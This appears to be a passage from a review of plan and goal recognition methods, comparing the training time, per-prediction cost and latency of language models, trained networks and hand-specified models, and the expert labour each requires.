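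Training WoRD on one graphics processor took less than a day for the simulations and a few hours for each set of traffic recordings. The hand-specified filters need no such training, but somebody has to write their model of motion.

### Paying for each prediction

The developer of a pretrained language model has already paid to train it, so the user needs no training examples for the task but pays for each prediction. In Gusmão and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 took about 16 seconds and cost about $0.02 per problem, and GPT-4o took about 10 seconds and cost about $0.01. The landmark method took about 3 seconds.

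A call to GPT-5.4 costs about two cents, but an observer may want an update after every action. Calling it after each of the 52 actions in an average Dock-Worker Robots plan would take about 14 minutes and cost about $1 per agent. A trained network such as GRNet could make the same 52 updates in about 3 seconds, if each update took as long as one of its usual problems.

The open-weight models were much slower. GPT-OSS took between 98 and 134 seconds on average, depending on how many actions were visible, and Qwen 3.5 often took more than 500. The open-weight models ran on a single graphics card with 11 gigabytes of memory, whereas the commercial models ran on their provider's computers, so the times reflect the hardware as well as the models.

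### Expert labour

These running times, given in seconds, leave out most of the work that a hand-specified model requires. An expert first has to write the planner's domain description and test whether the resulting plans make sense. If this takes one 40-hour week, it takes 120 times as long as training Maynard and colleagues' network for many maps. An hour of an expert's time also usually costs far more than an hour of computing.

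A hand-specified model still needs work after it first runs. The Markov logic model for Crystal Island improved when experts wrote new formulas, and there is no obvious point to stop. Changes in the surroundings also require more work, but adding a new appliance to a kitchen description may take minutes, whereas recording enough people using it to train a neural network could take weeks.

Learning also takes labour and computing that the training times don't include. Somebody has to choose the inputs, obtain the labels and check them for mistakes. Designers also try many versions of a network before settling on one. Bourgin and colleagues tested about 20,000 combinations of settings. If each test had taken only the 10 seconds that Maynard and colleagues' smallest network needed, the search would have taken more than two days on one machine.

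A system trained on a planner's output, such as GRNet, needs an expert to specify the planner's model, as well as data and computation for training. Language models may reduce the expert's work, since AutoToM used one to build Bayesian networks that were almost as accurate as those people specified by hand.
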